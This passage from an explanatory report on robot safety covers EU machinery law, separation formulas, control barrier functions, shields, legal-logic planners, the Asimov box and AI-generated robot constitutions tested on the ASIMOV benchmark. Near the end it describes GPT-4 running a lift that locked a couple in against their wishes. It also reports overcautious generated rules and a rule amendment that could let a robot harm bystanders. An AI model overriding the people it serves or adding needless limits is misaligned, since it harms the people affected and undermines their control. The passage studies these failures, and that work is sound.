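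- Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve. If the drink robot learns shorter routes, the company has to consider where those routes could lead.
- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
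- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

Under a more general rule, neither a machine nor its operator may change the machine's settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during learning. The drink robot could learn when the woman likes her tea, but not to ignore its speed limit near the bathroom.

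The limit on movement space is a constraint in the strict sense, because it applies no matter how much time a forbidden route would save. It also means the manufacturer doesn't have to predict everything the robot might learn. The limit on tasks is harder to apply. Fetching drinks is a defined task, but doing any chore the owner describes is a much vaguer one.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which leaves room for argument about whether the term covers a robot whose AI model learned its behaviour before the sale and has stayed fixed since.

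The Regulation covers only some of the harms that BS 8611 addresses. Manufacturers must reduce psychological stress on operators as far as possible, and must consider the stress of working close to moving parts. Its design requirements do not mention loss of human contact, and they even give facial expressions as an example of how a machine might respond to people. A smiling face could make the drink robot easier to understand, but it could also make the woman more likely to think the robot is fond of her.

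The July 2026 amendment changed how the Regulation fits with the EU's AI Act. Both laws were due to apply to AI that affects a machine's safety, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues had called confusing. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, legislators moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves it mainly to sector-specific law. The Commission now has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

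Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that would show what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record might exist if the braking system counts as self-evolving, but manufacturers keep it only to show conformity when a national authority asks, and the rule would not give the driver a right to see it.

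### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must eliminate hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks. ISO 13482 requires them to reduce risks to an acceptable level. In practice, standards committees and manufacturers make much of the decision about how far to reduce a risk. Critics object that experts are settling a moral question in meetings that most people never hear about. The standards are also often expensive to buy. In 2017, BS 8611 cost £158 for non-members of BSI.

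*Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, makes a related criticism of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The standard defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", but gives little guidance on what those concepts allow. Individuals have to judge for themselves, and they make predictable mistakes about risk. People also accept more risk when they have chosen it. Many tolerate injuries in professional boxing that they would not tolerate on a bus. Similarly, the woman may accept risks from her robot that a visiting neighbour, who did not choose it, would not.

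Johnsen and colleagues propose that manufacturers state the risks that remain, justify them and plan to keep reducing them. They don't conclude that the public should simply vote, because they think majority judgements are sound only when the majority understands the risk accurately, and people often fear unfamiliar dangers too much.

Defenders of the system can argue that it is more open than its critics suggest. According to BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, ethicists and philosophers worked on BS 8611 alongside engineers and safety experts. The first edition of BS 8611 listed 16 organisations that could help developers consult the public. BSI also takes comments on proposed standards through its website. In the EU, legislators write the basic requirements, and national governments can challenge a harmonised standard that does not fully meet them.

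Inviting public comment addresses the charge of secrecy better than the question of who decides. A comment form mainly reaches people who already know that a draft exists, and few 82-year-olds follow the work of standards committees. The proposal from Johnsen and colleagues would help the woman more if companies published the results, because her family could then see which risks the manufacturer had accepted on her behalf.

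China's industry ministry sought public comments on a much larger programme from 25 August to 23 September 2026. The draft, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ethical requirements, assessments of social impact and tests of what the robots can do. The ministry also wants a standard system of unique identifiers for humanoid robots, which could help investigators find out who is responsible for a robot, as Boden and colleagues recommended. Committees would still have to decide what the ethical requirements should be.

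## Keeping a moving robot inside its limits

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a machine that learns to stay inside its defined movement space, and ISO 13482 requires that the drink robot not pose an unacceptable risk to the woman in the hallway. Neither requirement can be sent to a motor as written, because motor commands are numbers, such as a speed or an acceleration, and are often updated hundreds of times a second. Engineers therefore have to turn each written limit into a calculation that the robot can finish before the next command is due.

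### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring is a method for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The robot slows down or stops early enough that nobody can reach it while it is moving. The protective separation distance, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the formula as

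S = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the robot's reaction time and a is its deceleration when braking. The time it takes to stop is v/a, and C is a margin for errors in sensing.

For a real robot arm, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a human walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. If the arm is moving towards someone at 0.5 metres per second, it needs another 0.2 seconds to stop after the reaction time.

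| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.2) | 0.56 |
| Robot moves before it reacts | 0.5 × 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.05 |
| Margin | | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.935 |

*Safe physical HRI* describes an arm that took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, in which time a person could walk 0.85 metres. The arm must begin to stop when the person is 0.935 metres away, or 1.48 metres if the arm is moving at 1 metre per second. Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so a robot that reacts and brakes faster can work much closer to people.

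The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, according to *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that it applies when the robot does not measure the person's speed. Better tracking can shorten the distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that continuously measure a person's position and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach. Robots with these systems can keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away.

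The 2025 edition of the industrial standard put the separation formula in a mandatory annex, but *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* notes that the standard's first part excludes service robots for the public and consumer products for the home. The drink robot's manufacturer could still use the formula if it justified the numbers. The woman with the stick walks more slowly than 1.6 metres per second, but her grandchild may run down the hallway much faster than that.

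### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function, h, is non-negative while the robot is safe. If the robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from people, and d is its distance from the nearest person, a simple choice is

h = d − 0.5.

The robot may only use commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In this example, the closing speed, at which the gap between robot and person shrinks, may not exceed α(d − 0.5). With α at 2 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 0.75 metres and zero at 0.5 metres. A robot that always approached at the limit would get ever closer to the half-metre line without crossing it.

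The limit works as a filter on commands from the robot's ordinary software. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes a version in which the filter picks the permitted command closest to the original. If the drink robot's route planner commands 0.8 metres per second towards a woman who is standing still, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at 1.5 metres from her and reduces it to 0.5 metres per second at 0.75 metres. This is a constraint in the strict sense because the filter doesn't take the value of the delivery into account.

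A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later, but it requires stronger braking. To follow the limit down from 2 metres per second with α at 2, the robot must begin by slowing at 4 metres per second squared, and the arm that Parma and colleagues used was set to brake at only 2.5. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related difficulty with commands that set the robot's acceleration. Such a command has no immediate effect on how fast the distance changes, so the simple condition can't restrict it. Engineers then need a function that accounts for speed and braking as well as distance.

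### A person walks towards a robot with a wall behind it

Closing speed includes the person's movement as well as the robot's. The table shows what the robot may do when someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, with α still at 2 per second.

| Distance | Limit on closing speed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.6 m/s | Stand still or back away |
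| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 1.1 m/s or more |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | Back away at 1.6 m/s or more |

If the robot has a wall behind it and the person is 0.75 metres away, the robot cannot back away, so every command breaks the rule. That includes standing still, which designers usually rely on as the one action that is always available.

The protective separation distance avoids this problem because it applies only to moving parts. A robot that has already stopped complies even if the person walks into it, which makes the rule close to Nozick's side constraints. The barrier function, by contrast, contains a small inaction clause, because it requires the robot to keep the distance above half a metre even when only the person is reducing it. No robot can guarantee that in a room with walls, since a determined person can always corner it.

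A designer could count only the robot's own speed towards the person. The robot would then always be allowed to stand still, but it would no longer have to move out of anyone's way. It could also keep approaching at 0.5 metres per second while someone hurried towards it from 0.75 metres away.

Other combinations of limits can also leave the robot without a permitted command. *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) proves that if two obstacles are too close together, a wheeled robot between them cannot satisfy both obstacles' constraints, so no permitted route goes through the gap. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that safety limits can conflict with the limits of the motors. For systems with linear equations of motion, they provide tests that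 show in advance whether a filter will have a permitted command available everywhere in a given region.

Obeying a command that is permitted now may lead the robot to a position where no permitted command is left. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) guarantees a permitted command at each moment inside the safe set but leaves the longer-term question for future work. *SC3BF* (2026) goes further for a car-like robot avoiding a moving obstacle with a known maximum speed. It proves that, with suitable settings, the filter can always find a permitted command while the robot is in its safe set, and that obeying the filter keeps the robot there. The proof applies only if the robot starts in that set, which it may not if someone switches on the drink robot while a child is already running at it.

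### What the proof guarantees

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), the foundational paper on these filters, defines safety as never leaving a set of safe states. A robot that starts in the set stays there if every command satisfies the condition. The proof relies on accurate equations for the robot's motion and accurate distance readings from its sensors.

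Small errors in the equations need not ruin the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the robot can still stay within a slightly larger set. In the half-metre example, suppose a wet floor adds 0.1 metres per second to the closing speed. The distance could then shrink to 0.45 metres, where the filter would make the robot back away at 0.1 metres per second, cancelling the slip. A company that needs a true half-metre could set the minimum at 0.55 metres.

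Designers can allow for larger surprises by assuming that people will move in the worst possible way. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calculates which states are still safe, given the robot's acceleration limits and obstacles that move in whatever way makes a collision hardest to avoid. The unsafe area around a walking pedestrian stretches in the direction the pedestrian is moving relative to the robot.

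### Tests on a robot arm

Parma and colleagues replaced the current distance in the barrier function with a predicted one. At each step, their program calculates how close the person and the arm would get if the arm began an emergency stop now, and requires that distance to stay above 0.25 metres. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop. For example, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 centimetres during a 0.35-second stop if their speed is steady, but only 44 centimetres if they are slowing by 2 metres per second squared, so the arm doesn't have to stop as early.

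Three controllers were compared in 15,000-second simulations that used the same recordings of human movement. One applied the standard separation rule and could only slow the arm along its planned path. The other two used the barrier function, and one of them also had to keep the arm close to its path.

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard separation rule | 41 | 100% |
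| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, kept close to the path | 789 | 93% |

The standard rule kept stopping the arm. With the least restrictive controller, the arm completed the most laps but swerved into the operator's part of the workspace. A filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command can still cause a large detour over many commands, which may confuse a person nearby. The lap counts measure productivity, so they don't show which controller was safest.

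The safety evidence comes from a test with a person and a real robot arm. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum, and the arm usually responded by moving away. But at some moments it was still moving towards the person because its motors could not reverse it fast enough. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but the test shows that this guarantee fails when a person moves faster than the arm can respond. They suggest a larger margin for such cases.

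If no permitted command exists, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. This is a sensible response to the wall problem, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The controller has only 2 milliseconds to find each command, and it missed that deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. After each miss, the arm repeats its previous command. At half a metre per second, it moves only a millimetre in that cycle, so an isolated miss hardly matters, though a long run of them would.

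Hard braking is less suitable for a two-legged robot, because it may fall over. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics that moves aside, stops or sits down when people come near. Sitting is a more stable safe state than standing, though the robot may still be in someone's way.

### Shields for robots that learn

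In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield is a program that sits between the learner and the motors and replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. Shields usually work with a model that divides the world into separate states and actions, while the barrier filter does a similar job for continuous quantities such as speed.

To build a shield, engineers start with the states that break the rule. They then add every state from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding those states, and repeat this step until no more states qualify. The shield blocks any action that could lead into the resulting set. In the hallway, it would stop the drink robot from passing the bathroom door at full speed, even if the door were closed, because the woman might come out too late for the robot to brake. It would also keep the robot away from dead ends where someone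 could corner it. If the model allows people to walk anywhere at any speed, there may be no safe states left, but the engineers learn this before anyone uses the robot.

The shield guarantees that the robot never breaks the rule, even while it is still learning, if three conditions hold. The model must include everything that could happen, the robot must correctly identify its current state, and it must start in a safe state. The guarantee then holds however unpredictably the learner behaves.

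*UEREBot* (2026) combines a learned walking program for a four-legged robot with a barrier filter that checks the program's commands. The program gave the robot the agility to dodge fast-moving obstacles. Without the filter, the robot sometimes hit a stationary obstacle nearby while dodging, and the filter prevented this.

### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into training instead. The learner looks for the behaviour that

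maximises E[Σr] while keeping E[Σc] ≤ L.

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, L is the limit and E means the average over many runs. For the drink robot, the reward could be 1 for each delivery and the cost 1 for each collision. With a limit of 0.01 per delivery, the robot is allowed to collide with someone once in every hundred deliveries.

A limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery on average therefore permits individual collisions. A fleet of 10,000 robots making ten deliveries a day each could have 1,000 collisions a day and still comply. The risk can also be unfairly distributed. If one home in a hundred has a very narrow hallway, the robot could collide with someone on every delivery there and nowhere else, and the average would still be 0.01. A strict constraint would protect the people in those homes too.

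Setting L to zero formally removes this permission, but trials alone cannot confirm that the robot complies. After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 0.3%. The learner also has to experience collisions, at least in simulation, to learn what causes them. The guarantee holds only if training finds a solution that meets the limit and the real homes resemble the training ones.

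Limiting expected cost is more useful for harms that build up gradually, such as noise or wear on the floor, where the total matters more than any single event. Unlike shields, it doesn't require a complete model of the world. A company could train the robot to keep the expected number of near misses low and add a filter to prevent the remaining collisions.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of method in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of AI models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. They point out that every safety check takes time, and that a correct decision is useless if it arrives too late. So the robot needs a fast filter close to the motors, whatever else its designers have trained it to do.

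### Blocking violations and pricing them

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares blocking forbidden actions with penalising them. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the rules prohibited using the centre cell without permission. One planner ignored the rules. Another deducted a penalty equal to half a cell of progress towards the goal for each violation. A third discarded any push that it predicted would break a rule. Each planner made 400 attempts.

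| Planner | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Charged for violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocked violations | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Blocking produced the most lawful behaviour, but about a third of the attempts still broke the rule. The planner had to predict where each push would leave the cube, and some predictions were wrong. Adding a 4-centimetre margin around the cube raised compliance with the full set of rules from 64.7% to 88.7%, and more attempts reached the goal. This margin serves the same purpose as C in the separation formula.

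Caution may not be the only reason the robot lost a third of its deliveries. If the cube entered the centre illegally, a sign could turn red and require the robot to stop moving. The planner that blocked violations always stopped the robot, so a single mistake could end the task. The planner that penalised violations stopped it only 38% of the time and often carried on to the goal.

None of the three planners in this test learned its behaviour from costs, so the result doesn't show how well constrained reinforcement learning would have done. It does suggest what happens under a fixed penalty when progress is worth more than the penalty.

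### From a legal rule to a number

Waldner and colleagues wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. The centre cell was normally forbidden. When the sign was yellow, the robot had to take the cube to a checkpoint first, where the sign turned green if the cube had stayed out of the centre. The green sign gave permission to use the centre cell, and this permission overrode the ban.

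Before each push, the system worked through four steps:

1. A learned model predicted the result of each possible push.
2. Another program estimated from the prediction where the cube would be.
3. The logic used these facts, and the colour of the sign, to decide which rules applied.
4. The planner discarded the pushes that would break them.

Each legal decision took about 17 milliseconds, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push. The system also recorded which rule applied and why. When the robot had an opportunity to enter the centre, it did so 7% of the time if the law banned entry and 54% of the time if the law permitted it.

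The rules also covered what to do after a violation, which standard deontic logic handles badly, as Chisholm's paradox shows. If the cube was in the centre illegally, the robot had a fallback duty to move it out. To test this, midway through each attempt Waldner and colleagues added a rule ordering the cube back to its starting cell and changed the sign to forbid the centre again. In 152 attempts, the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 114 of them the robot had moved it out by the next step.

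The engineers still had to decide how to interpret a correct legal conclusion. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the middle of the cube or to its whole area, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube came to rest. Waldner and colleagues use the term "ontological isomorphism gap" for this problem, in which one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into limits that a planner can use. They rescored the same 400 attempts by the blocking planner under each interpretation.

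| When the rule applies | Only the middle of the cube counts | The whole cube counts |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout each push | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Only when the cube is at rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The robot behaved identically in all four cases, yet its compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. A manufacturer could therefore improve its reported safety record by choosing a lenient interpretation. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule with the measurement its drafters intended, so that an auditor can check the engineer's choice.

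The same gap exists in the Machinery Regulation's requirement that a machine stay within its movement space. If the drink robot may not enter the bathroom, the company has to decide whether its tray may cross the threshold while its wheels stay in the hallway. For privacy, it hardly matters where the wheels are, because a camera can record the room through an open door. Engineers can enforce any of these limits precisely, but they can't tell from the rule's wording which one was intended.

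### The Asimov box

Researchers at Princeton University are developing a separate checker for robots that take orders through a language model. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) present it in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* as hardware and software that would stop people from using civilian robots for harmful purposes. The language model sends its planned commands to the box through a one-way connection. The box checks them against its rules and passes them to the motors, changing them if necessary.

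The box never receives the user's request. The language model is meant to be helpful, so a user might persuade it to do something dangerous, but the user cannot influence the box directly in the same way. The design is based on equipment for nuclear inspections, which also keeps the host's part of the system separate from the inspector's.

In their example, a user asks the robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container. This is harmless if the cube is aluminium but not if it is uranium, and a camera may not be able to tell the difference. The box handles the plan in one of three ways:

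- If the plan is safe and the box is sufficiently certain of this, the robot carries it out.
- If the box is uncertain, it chooses a test that could change the decision and is worth the cost, such as weighing the cube or using a Geiger counter. It then checks the plan again.
- If the plan is unsafe or the box cannot verify it, the box drops the plan without telling the user.

Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the physical tests with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. A barrier function could have kept Spot at a safe distance from everyone while it loaded the uranium, so the box addresses a danger that limits on movement do not. Dropping plans silently may make it harder for a malicious user to find a way around the rules, but an honest user would not know why the robot had stopped.

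Despite its name, the box implements only part of Asimov's First Law. It leaves out the inaction clause because, like Arkin's ethical governor, it only checks what other software proposes. Glaser and colleagues don't report how often the box misses a dangerous plan or blocks a harmless one.

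## Rules in plain language for robots run by AI models

Semantic safety means avoiding dangers that depend on what things are and mean. A barrier function could keep a robot half a metre from everyone in the room while it served peanuts to someone with an allergy. Like the uranium cube in the Asimov box example, the peanuts are dangerous however carefully the robot moves them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, add that a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, tilt a wine glass while carrying it or point a knife at anyone. Nobody could write out every such danger in the form that Weld and Etzioni's planner needed.

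For a long time, engineers could not give a robot a rule in ordinary words. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws were in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Large language models, and related models that also interpret images, removed this obstacle. An engineer can now put a sentence such as "do not serve nuts to anyone who is allergic to them" into the model's instructions, add a picture from the robot's camera, and ask the model whether an order breaks the rule.

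Robots of this kind often use two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. A reasoning model observes the room, talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and a second model turns each step into commands for the motors. A rule about nuts naturally belongs in the reasoning model, because the second model only has to move the bowl.

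### From hand-written rules to generated ones

A robot constitution is a set of behaviour rules in ordinary language, given to the AI model that directs a robot. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method that the company Anthropic developed for training chatbots. In this method, a model criticises its own answers against a randomly chosen principle, rewrites them, and is then trained on the improved answers (He, Nadeem and colleagues, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A robot constitution can work more simply, because the developer can put the rules at the start of the model's instructions and change them without retraining the model.

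Google DeepMind wrote an early robot constitution by hand for AutoRT, a 2024 system in which a language model directed robots and criticised its own plans. The rules covered safety and the limits of the robot's body. Sermanet and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, thought that people writing rules by hand would miss too many rare dangers. They had AI models generate rules in four steps:

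1. Take a picture from a video of an ordinary task in a home or office.
2. Ask a model for a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Ask the model to imagine several situations that fit the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. Ask it for rules that would prevent the bad instructions.

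The chainsaw picture produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The imagined situations matter because the same instruction can be right in one and wrong in another. A demolition robot may need to pick up the chainsaw to cut through a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dining table should leave it alone.

Sermanet and colleagues also took dangers from hospital records. About 100 American hospitals contribute to a national database of roughly 500,000 injuries a year, with short descriptions such as that of a 56-year-old woman who cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. A model turned reports from 2023 into situations with safer and riskier actions, which the researchers used as test questions. The rules in their image-based constitutions came only from the pictures, so the injury questions test whether those rules also help with dangers from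 a different source.

Thousands of generated rules overlap and conflict. A companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), describes a way to merge them. A model goes through the rules one at a time, rejects any with ethical problems and, when two overlap, keeps the more important one. In producing a constitution of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems.

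Some of the generated rules are still strange. One of them, "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", would confine the drink robot to the kitchen whenever someone shut the door. Sermanet and colleagues note that a health-care establishment might want this rule, and recommend that people review and edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work.

### Checking an instruction against the rules

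To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, the camera image, a description of the situation and the instruction, and outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef was instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model classified this as a violation, cited a rule about fire or electrical hazards, and suggested turning the stove off first. A reader can look up the cited rule and judge whether it applies, which is much harder to do with a habit the robot has learned from examples.

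Sermanet and colleagues also tried the check on live video. When someone proposed using a knife on a banana, the model found no violation. When a hand lay on the chopping board, the model gave a 92% probability of a violation and cited a rule against harming living things. But in other trials it flagged cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers count the banana result as a failure of common sense, but not the egg result, because people disagree about the ethics of eating animal products.

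A drink robot that refuses to slice a lime is only a nuisance. But the word "fragile" is just as vague when a robot must decide how to help a frail woman out of her chair, where a mistake could injure her.

### Amending rules by counterexample

Generated rules are often too blunt for unusual cases, so Sermanet and colleagues had a model look for exceptions. The model invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of passes.

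The paper illustrates this with Asimov's First Law. A robot surgeon might refuse a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure them. Amending the law to tell the robot to minimise harm permits the operation, but it also turns a constraint into a goal. The robot could then knock over a bystander in the hospital corridor to reach a dying patient.

Amendments can also make a rule stricter. *SciFi-Benchmark* amends a rule by asking directly for ethical problems with it instead of inventing a situation. One rule, inspired by Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". By the fifth amendment, the robot could not defend itself if doing so posed any risk of harm to a human. This closes a dangerous loophole, but the amended rule, like Asimov's laws, has no cut-off below which a risk is small enough to accept.

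The rules also get longer. Ten passes expanded one set of 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to about 67,000, or more than 2,000 characters per rule.

### What the first ASIMOV benchmark found

In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues released these situations and questions as the ASIMOV benchmark. It contains nearly three million instructions, but almost all are unlabelled training material. The scores depend on 1,140 human labels. The agreement rate is the percentage of cases in which the model and the people agree on whether an instruction is undesirable.

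They compared 339 constitutions using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In the ordinary mode, the model applied the rules. In the flipped mode, it was told to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. The flipped mode tests how much guidance the text itself provides if the model's own values are unreliable.

| Rules given to the model | Characters | Ordinary | Flipped | Average |
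|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

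The best average was 84.3%, and most of the improvement over having no rules came from the flipped mode. In the ordinary mode, nearly 300,000 characters of rules raised agreement by only about four percentage points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. With only the words "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3% in the ordinary mode. Most of the knowledge evidently came from the model rather than the rules.

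Short rules are much weaker in the flipped mode, where the model has good and bad reversed. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do scored 88.8% in the ordinary mode after one amendment, but 61.3% in the flipped mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules work better in the flipped mode because applying them takes less moral judgement. For example, a model can detect whether a robot has left a fenced area without classifying leaving as good or bad.

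Amendment raised the average for the 32 image rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, those rules had scored worse in the ordinary mode than no rules. Asimov's laws scored higher than the 32 unamended rules, but their score fell with amendment, perhaps because phrases such as "minimise harm" leave even more to the model's judgement.

The longest constitution is about the length of a short novel, and the model has to process all of it for each check. A family could hardly review it before letting the robot into their home. The 128 science-fiction rules are about a seventeenth of the length and scored less than three points lower. The top score is probably slightly too high, because picking the best of 339 constitutions on the same questions favours those that scored well by chance.

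The effect of a constitution also depends on the model. On the injury questions alone, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Six generated rules raised both, to 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. This part of the benchmark has only 163 labelled answers, so a change of two points is about three answers.

### Constitutions tested on science fiction

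For the science-fiction rules, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model to recall important decisions made by robots or AIs in 824 films, novels, programmes and scientific books. The model then wrote other good and bad choices for each. The test set has 51 questions from six works, including Asimov's "Runaround" and the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer refuses to let an astronaut back inside. Three people labelled the answers, and the main scores use only the 189 on which all three agreed, which probably leaves out the hardest cases.

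| Rules given to the model | Ordinary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 science-fiction rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels only 21.2% of the time, which is expected because stories need something to go wrong. Three very different human-written constitutions had identical scores in the ordinary mode. The amended Three Laws scored highest in that mode, but their agreement fell by more than half in the flipped mode.

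An experiment on a small text model also suggests that the wording of broad principles matters little when the model's own judgement is sound. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained the model on a code-hacking task that tends to make its behaviour worse in general, and added a step in which it checked its answers against a version of the Three Laws. It made a negligible difference when Kolář instead used the Three Laws with the Zeroth Law added, the question "what would Jesus do?", or the standard of a reasonable, law-abiding person.

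Sermanet and colleagues argue that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its orders as badly as the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and converts the whole planet into them. Their evidence is that Gemini recognised that nobody wanted this outcome. But Gemini was judging written options, including some from stories it already knew. A model can identify the bad answer on a questionnaire and still behave badly during a long task in which nobody has set out the options for it.

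### The couple in the lift

A case that He and colleagues tried with GPT-4 shows more clearly how hard it is to apply a short rule. The model operated a lift under the Three Laws. An earlier passenger had told it that a deadly virus was spreading and the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were. A couple who seemed unaware of this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in to keep them safe. When it later learned that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would probably do more harm than good.

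The text of the laws supported both of GPT-4's decisions. The inaction clause required it to protect the couple, and their order to go to the lobby ranked lower. But locking people in a lift is also a way of injuring them, so the first half of the same law could have required it to open the doors at once. The laws don't specify how long people must be confined before it counts as harm, or how far a robot should trust a stranger's account of an epidemic. This single conversation shows that understanding English is not enough to make the Three Laws safe, though it can't show how often a model would act this way.

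According to He and colleagues, some rules are ambiguous because they are vague or contradictory from the start, while others seem clear until someone applies them to a new case. A model told to minimise harm might count only bodily injury in one conversation and include hurt feelings or a damaged reputation in the next. Another principle in Anthropic's original list favoured responses that were less risky for humanity in the long run. He and colleagues point out that a model could read this as permission to act against individual users, much as Asimov's robots read the Zeroth Law.

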